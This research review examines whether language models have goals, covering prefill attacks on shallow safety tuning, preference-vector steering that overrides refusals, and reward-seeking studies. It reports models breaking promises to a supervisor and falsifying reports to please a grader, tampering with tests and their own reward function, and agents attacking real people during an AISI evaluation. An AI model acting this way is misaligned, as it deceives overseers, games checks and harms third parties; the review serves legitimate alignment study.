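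Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety tuning mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. An attacker can exploit this by writing the opening of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to language models' tendency to continue as they have begun. Suppose an untuned model starts a refusal 5% of the time, but continues each refusal it has started with a probability of 99% per token. When training raises a token's probability, the push on its logit is proportional to one minus its current probability, which is 0.95 for the first token of the refusal and 0.01 for each later one. If tuning raises the first token's probability from 5% to 90% and each later token's from 99% to 99.5%, the first token has a log-ratio of 2.9 and twenty later tokens together have a log-ratio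 of 0.1, so almost all the implicit reward for refusing comes from the first token.

More recent measurements suggest that this depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calculated how much tuning lowers the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers, given the unsafe text before it. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary training lowered it by 3.3 on average, making each token about 27 times less probable. A method that presents the training examples in stages lowered it by 9.0. The exact sizes may be unreliable, because tuned models rarely write such text and log-ratios for improbable text are often unreliable. But the staged method also made models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer, as deeper suppression should.

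*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason before answering. Its method trains them to reason about safety, and their KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and stays low on general ones. But a high divergence doesn't show what changed, because a new style of reasoning would raise it at every position even if the model decided at the first position whether to refuse.

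Whether a model with shallow tuning helps or refuses depends largely on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Evidence about the model's preferences may therefore be easiest to find there.

### Directions that predict a model's choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a representation of preference at that position. They repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, much as developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, but with the language model as the annotator. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of its prompt. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

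| Test of the preference vector | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Separation of true from false statements (Cohen's d) | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Chance of choosing the favoured task as steering goes from negative to positive | 1% to 99% | no comparable effect |

For the last test, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other task. At the strongest setting, where the added vector was 6% of the typical size of a hidden state, this almost completely determined Gemma's choice, even when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose which range of strengths to display after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely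 to depend on the range they chose.

Being able to decode a preference from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so the two need separate tests. The probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but steering along the probe's direction worked only in Gemma. Qwen may represent its preferences in a form that one direction at one layer can't control, perhaps because it sends each token through only some of its parts. The experiment leaves open whether Qwen uses the direction. Even in Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe predicted best later, at layer 32, so the representation that is easiest to decode may be partly a result of the choice instead of its cause.

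A probe could also predict choices from a task's subject, even if the network evaluated nothing. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the character the model played. In Gemma's default role as an assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than matched benign ones. When the model was prompted to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher than the benign ones. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which represents content, still scored the harmful tasks lower. Telling a model "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the changes in score correlated with the changes in its choices at about 0.95.

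The vector may reflect the instructions in the prompt more than any preference. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make Gemma choose tasks that go against the character it was told to play. But steering along the same direction also overrides refusals and makes the model less likely to raise ethical concerns, so its effects extend well beyond task choice. They also found several directions at right angles to one another that predict choices. Removing one might change little if the others still carry the information, which would make the test of removing a single direction hard to interpret.

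The assistant and the other characters seem to share some machinery for marking a task as favourable, but they differ in which tasks they mark. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' utilities were negatively correlated (−0.15). Steering with the vector controlled the choices of all six other characters that Gilg and colleagues tried. The researchers found no sign that the characters share an underlying set of preferences. In Qwen, a probe trained on the assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version that developers had fine-tuned to be sadistic, and vice versa. A probe trained on a model's usual behaviour may therefore fail when the model's character changes, which is a practical problem for monitoring.

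Other work has found related directions. According to Gilg and colleagues, in 2025 Lu and colleagues extracted a single axis from a Qwen model's stated value judgements, and moving along it changed the model's answers about values, sentiment and truth. Sofroniew and colleagues identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its text. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising a request as harmful and for refusing it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it, and a probe for harmfulness doesn't measure disapproval.

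Unlike log-ratios, the preference vector also scores different tasks on a common scale. In Gemma, those scores are the best evidence here of an evaluation that affects what the model does. They don't show that the model has an aim, however. Steering changes which of two tasks looks better to the model when it chooses, but this doesn't show that the model would act to bring about situations that score highly.

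### Knowing about a reward and pursuing it

A network can also represent a reward as a fact about the world. Suppose its training text includes articles reporting that people who grade chatbots favour long answers. A probe might then decode "graders would like this" from the hidden states, and the model would use that knowledge if someone asked about graders. To conclude that the model aims at graders' approval, we would need evidence that it lengthens answers to get that approval, even when a short answer would serve the user better. A high implicit reward for long answers wouldn't show this, because training could have made long answers a habit without the model representing graders at all.

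Researchers can test methods for answering such questions only if they already know the right answer. *AuditBench* (2026) therefore provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that researchers planted. Automated investigators try to discover the behaviour using tools that examine only the model's output (*black-box* tools) or look inside the network (*white-box* tools). Black-box tools used with a structured procedure worked best overall. White-box tools helped beyond ordinary prompting on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the investigators to use directly. Even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the investigators often failed to use it well.

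Success on these models may not carry over to behaviour that develops by accident. The planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than months of training on many tasks. Investigators could also find real oddities of the original model that nobody planted, which makes their success harder to score.

Major laboratories have lowered their expectations of fully explaining a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already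 bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey gives two reasons why the need to look inside models is growing. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. And after an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Current methods can help if combined with interventions. If a direction predicts an action, and altering the direction changes the action, that is good evidence about one decision in one model. To find out whether the model was pursuing a goal, investigators also have to change its circumstances and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

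## Does a model want what its implicit reward scores highly?

A deployed model runs without its reference model, so it is unlikely to calculate its implicit reward and try to raise it. It could still aim at something that high-scoring responses have in common, such as being honest, satisfying the user or earning a good grade. Researchers disagree about whether tuned models have such aims and what evidence would show that they do.

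### When a reward is more than a redescription

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so the implicit reward formula alone is not evidence that a model has a goal. On the *as-if* view, saying that a model wants a high reward means only that it behaves as if it did. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) note that philosophers often argue that utility functions fitted to choices "come cheap". For them, the real test is whether a model's preferences belong to a coherent set of values that extends to new cases.

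A fitted reward is more informative if it is much shorter than the behaviour it describes. A list of log-ratios for every response is as long as the policy. But suppose a model chooses between 500 outcomes two at a time, which makes 124,750 pairs. If 1,000 numbers predict nearly all those choices, the choices have a structure that arbitrary ones lack. For example, if coin flips decided the choices among three options, they would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 25% of the time.

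The reward should also stay about the same when the question is reworded. Otherwise, it describes the question more than the model. The most informative test is whether it predicts what the model does in a new situation, especially one where different aims would lead to different actions. For example, a model that writes long answers to please graders should write shorter ones when it learns that graders prefer them.

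### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning shapes a policy without making reward the policy's goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were mostly about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training hasn't strengthened any computation aimed at pressing it.

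Turner argues that training can select for models that get high reward without producing models that seek it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Implicit rewards are ambiguous in the same way, since a high log-ratio doesn't show which feature of a response the model was reacting to.

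Turner limited the argument to algorithms, such as PPO, that adjust a policy directly, without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records a reply by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for systems that search for high-scoring actions as they run, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. A training algorithm can also maximise reward while the policy it produces aims at something else, so part of the dispute is about whether people mean the algorithm or the policy.

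Language models create a further problem for the argument because they have read a great deal about reward during pretraining. Turner had assumed that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training can't strengthen a desire for it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws that part of the argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than before. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both.

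That definition excludes most of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code is exploiting a badly specified task, but it may not care about the reward signal. Anthropic gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function, but Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to another goal.

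Some readers of the essay doubted that the distinction matters much. One suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, in a sense of "task" that includes tampering with tests. Such a model could be dangerous even if it did not seek the reward value stored in the computer. Another reader replied that the distinction affects what developers should protect, because securing the reward function becomes more urgent if a model seeks the signal itself.

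### Models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what leadership wanted, never how a model responded.

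Both the developers and the grader have to appear because a model might otherwise infer that its developers want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

They then gave the models a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often two checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning run broke the promise.

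| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks doesn't explain the late checkpoint's 78-point gap. Nor does loyalty to the developer, because the leadership's stated preference opposed the grader's in both conditions. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. As training went on, the checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between the other parties.

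This is the kind of prediction in a new situation that the as-if view requires. It doesn't contradict Turner's main prediction, though, because the models didn't try to interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their evidence does count against the simpler idea that reward instills only habits that don't involve a grader.

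Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. On one coding-style choice, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to alter its tests shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before such training and 15 after. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

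The trend over training comes from a single run, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. Fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the same documents had a much smaller effect on the early checkpoint, so they can't explain the whole result. Højmark and colleagues considered whether late checkpoints absorb the documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain the change.

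### The tuned model as a character

Reward-seeking could itself be a trait of a character the model plays. Ajayi and colleagues trace this view to Shanahan and colleagues and to the writer janus, who proposed that a model learns many possible characters in pretraining and takes on one or another in conversation. In more recent work, including a 2026 paper by Marks and colleagues, a character corresponds to stable internal representations that connect many parts of the model's behaviour.

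The formula for the ideal RLHF policy can express this idea. Suppose the reference model is a mixture of characters c:

π_ref(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here p(c | x) is a character's share for the prompt, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that this character gives response y. Tuning multiplies each character's share by the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that character would give, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose a careful character gives good answers 90% of the time, a careless one does so 20% of the time, and each has a share of 50%. With a reward of 1 for good answers, 0 for bad ones and β = 0.5, tuning raises the careful character's share to 75%.

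The formula treats each prompt separately, so by itself it implies nothing about how the model will behave on other prompts. The character view also assumes that the network uses the same characters for many prompts. If so, rewarding careful arithmetic might also make the model more careful about medical advice, even if training never rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of a harmful version of this effect, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

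On this view, the model wants what its current character wants. This fits the evidence that an assistant and an evil character share machinery for choosing tasks but favour different ones. Turner likewise suggests that a model might seek reward because it has read that clever AIs do so and identifies itself as one. Researchers could test this by training a model without any text about AI. If reinforcement learning still made the model seek reward, the stereotype couldn't be the cause.

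The weakness of the character view is that it can explain almost any behaviour after the fact by naming a suitable character. It makes a risky prediction only if someone specifies in advance which traits go together. It also leaves open how stable the character is, which depends on whether its preferences are consistent from one choice to the next.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that language models have real values. They collected 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders.

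They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which an outcome's value varies from one choice to the next. In the version they used, due to Thurstone, the utility of outcome o follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). This gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise and a separate amount of noise for each outcome. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%.

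Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle. The larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as rational choice theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

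The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper calculates such exchange rates by fitting the curve a · ln(N) + b to each group's utilities, where N is the number of lives. When the curve is flat, a mild preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. The exchange rate is then ten to one, because 0.2 · ln(10) is 0.46. But if each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

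The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues made superficial changes, such as translating the questions, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options or placing a question after a long software task. When models had no clear preference between two options, they often chose the same letter in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, and the fitted utilities match the choices better when they average over the two orders.

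### Neutral answers and improved options

Changing the permitted answers had a larger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. The model produced a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale that forced a preference, but consistently valued lives equally when the scale included a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral.

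A neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing than a forced choice. Training may have taught a model to answer that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o might deny its bias if asked outright. But a ranking that appears only when the model can't be neutral may just describe how it breaks ties. A tie-breaking rule such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet is consistent, so it would pass a test for cycles.

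Ajayi and colleagues instead made the options better or worse. If a model prefers a week's holiday to a bicycle, it should also prefer a better holiday to the same bicycle. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A ladder passed a comparison if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

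Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The models could identify the better version of an outcome, ranking two versions correctly 97.3% of the time. But the test is strict, because a single dip along a ladder of seven versions counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, an 8% chance at each of the six steps up the ladder would produce about the average result. A version's place on the ladder still helped predict held-out choices.

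These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring versions on a ladder differ only a little. The models seem to have a rough ordering that is unreliable for close comparisons. Reversals were most common for religion and personal freedom, topics on which the writers of the training text probably disagreed.

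The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table gives pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made preferences more coherent at every model size, but the middle model was the most coherent with or without it. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a larger model can have less coherent preferences than a smaller one in the same family.

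### What a model makes likely, says and does

Probabilities, stated choices and actions that involve a sacrifice can support different conclusions about what a model wants. The log-ratios that define implicit reward cover every response to a prompt, but they can't be used to compare responses to different prompts and may reflect habits rather than wants. Stated choices put unrelated outcomes on one scale, but training has shaped those statements too. An action that sacrifices something else is better evidence of motivation, provided we know what counts as a sacrifice for a language model.

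Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect how well a model does a task. They repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other language models, which couldn't see the offer, judged which text was better. The table shows how often they chose the text written for the high-ranked outcome, leaving out ties.

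| Conditions compared | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The offers made no reliable difference, although the models could clearly write better when told to. Offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing. Offering outcomes with higher utilities didn't help more, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

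The models may have given no weight to an imaginary sponsor. But harmful causes made their work worse, even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models gave consequences some weight. The researchers had picked causes that safety training probably discouraged, and the poorer work may have been a partial refusal. Preferences that developers train directly may therefore affect a model's work in ways that its ranking of countries or animals doesn't. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

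A more serious conflict between judgement and action occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were disabled for the test. That October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project.

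When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked no less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Since the model could recognise the harm, ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks. It seems that this judgement didn't control what the model did during the task.

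Implicit rewards are consistent with both results. "That would be harmful" can have a high log-ratio as an answer to a question, and so can persistence in the middle of a long task. The formula doesn't require scores on different prompts to reflect a single set of priorities. If the judgement did express a preference, progress on the task outweighed it in that setting.

The model may also have doubted what AISI told it about the target. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower rate could reflect better priorities or greater suspicion. Asking for the judgement in the middle of the task would show whether the model still considered the attack harmful. Offering a harmless way to finish would show whether it attacked only because it saw no alternative.

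### Where the positions make different predictions

The as-if view lets researchers fit a reward to any of these results, but unlike the other positions, it doesn't predict the result of the next experiment.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shapes behaviour without becoming its aim | The model passes up reward that comes without the task | It reliably takes such reward across many settings |
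| The model seeks the grader's approval | Its actions follow its beliefs about the grader, even against users or developers | Changing those beliefs has no effect |
| The model plays a character | Traits that belong together change together, including ones that nobody trained | They change independently |
| The model has stable utilities | One ranking predicts its choices, effort and actions in different settings | The ranking predicts only answers to forced choices |

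More than one of these positions could be right about the same model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training, but rely on a general sense of what pleases users in ordinary conversation. In the AISI scenario, researchers could separately vary the model's beliefs about the grader, its assigned character and the consequences for the target. If only the beliefs about the grader changed the rate of attacks, that would be evidence for approval-seeking rather than a stable concern for the outcome.
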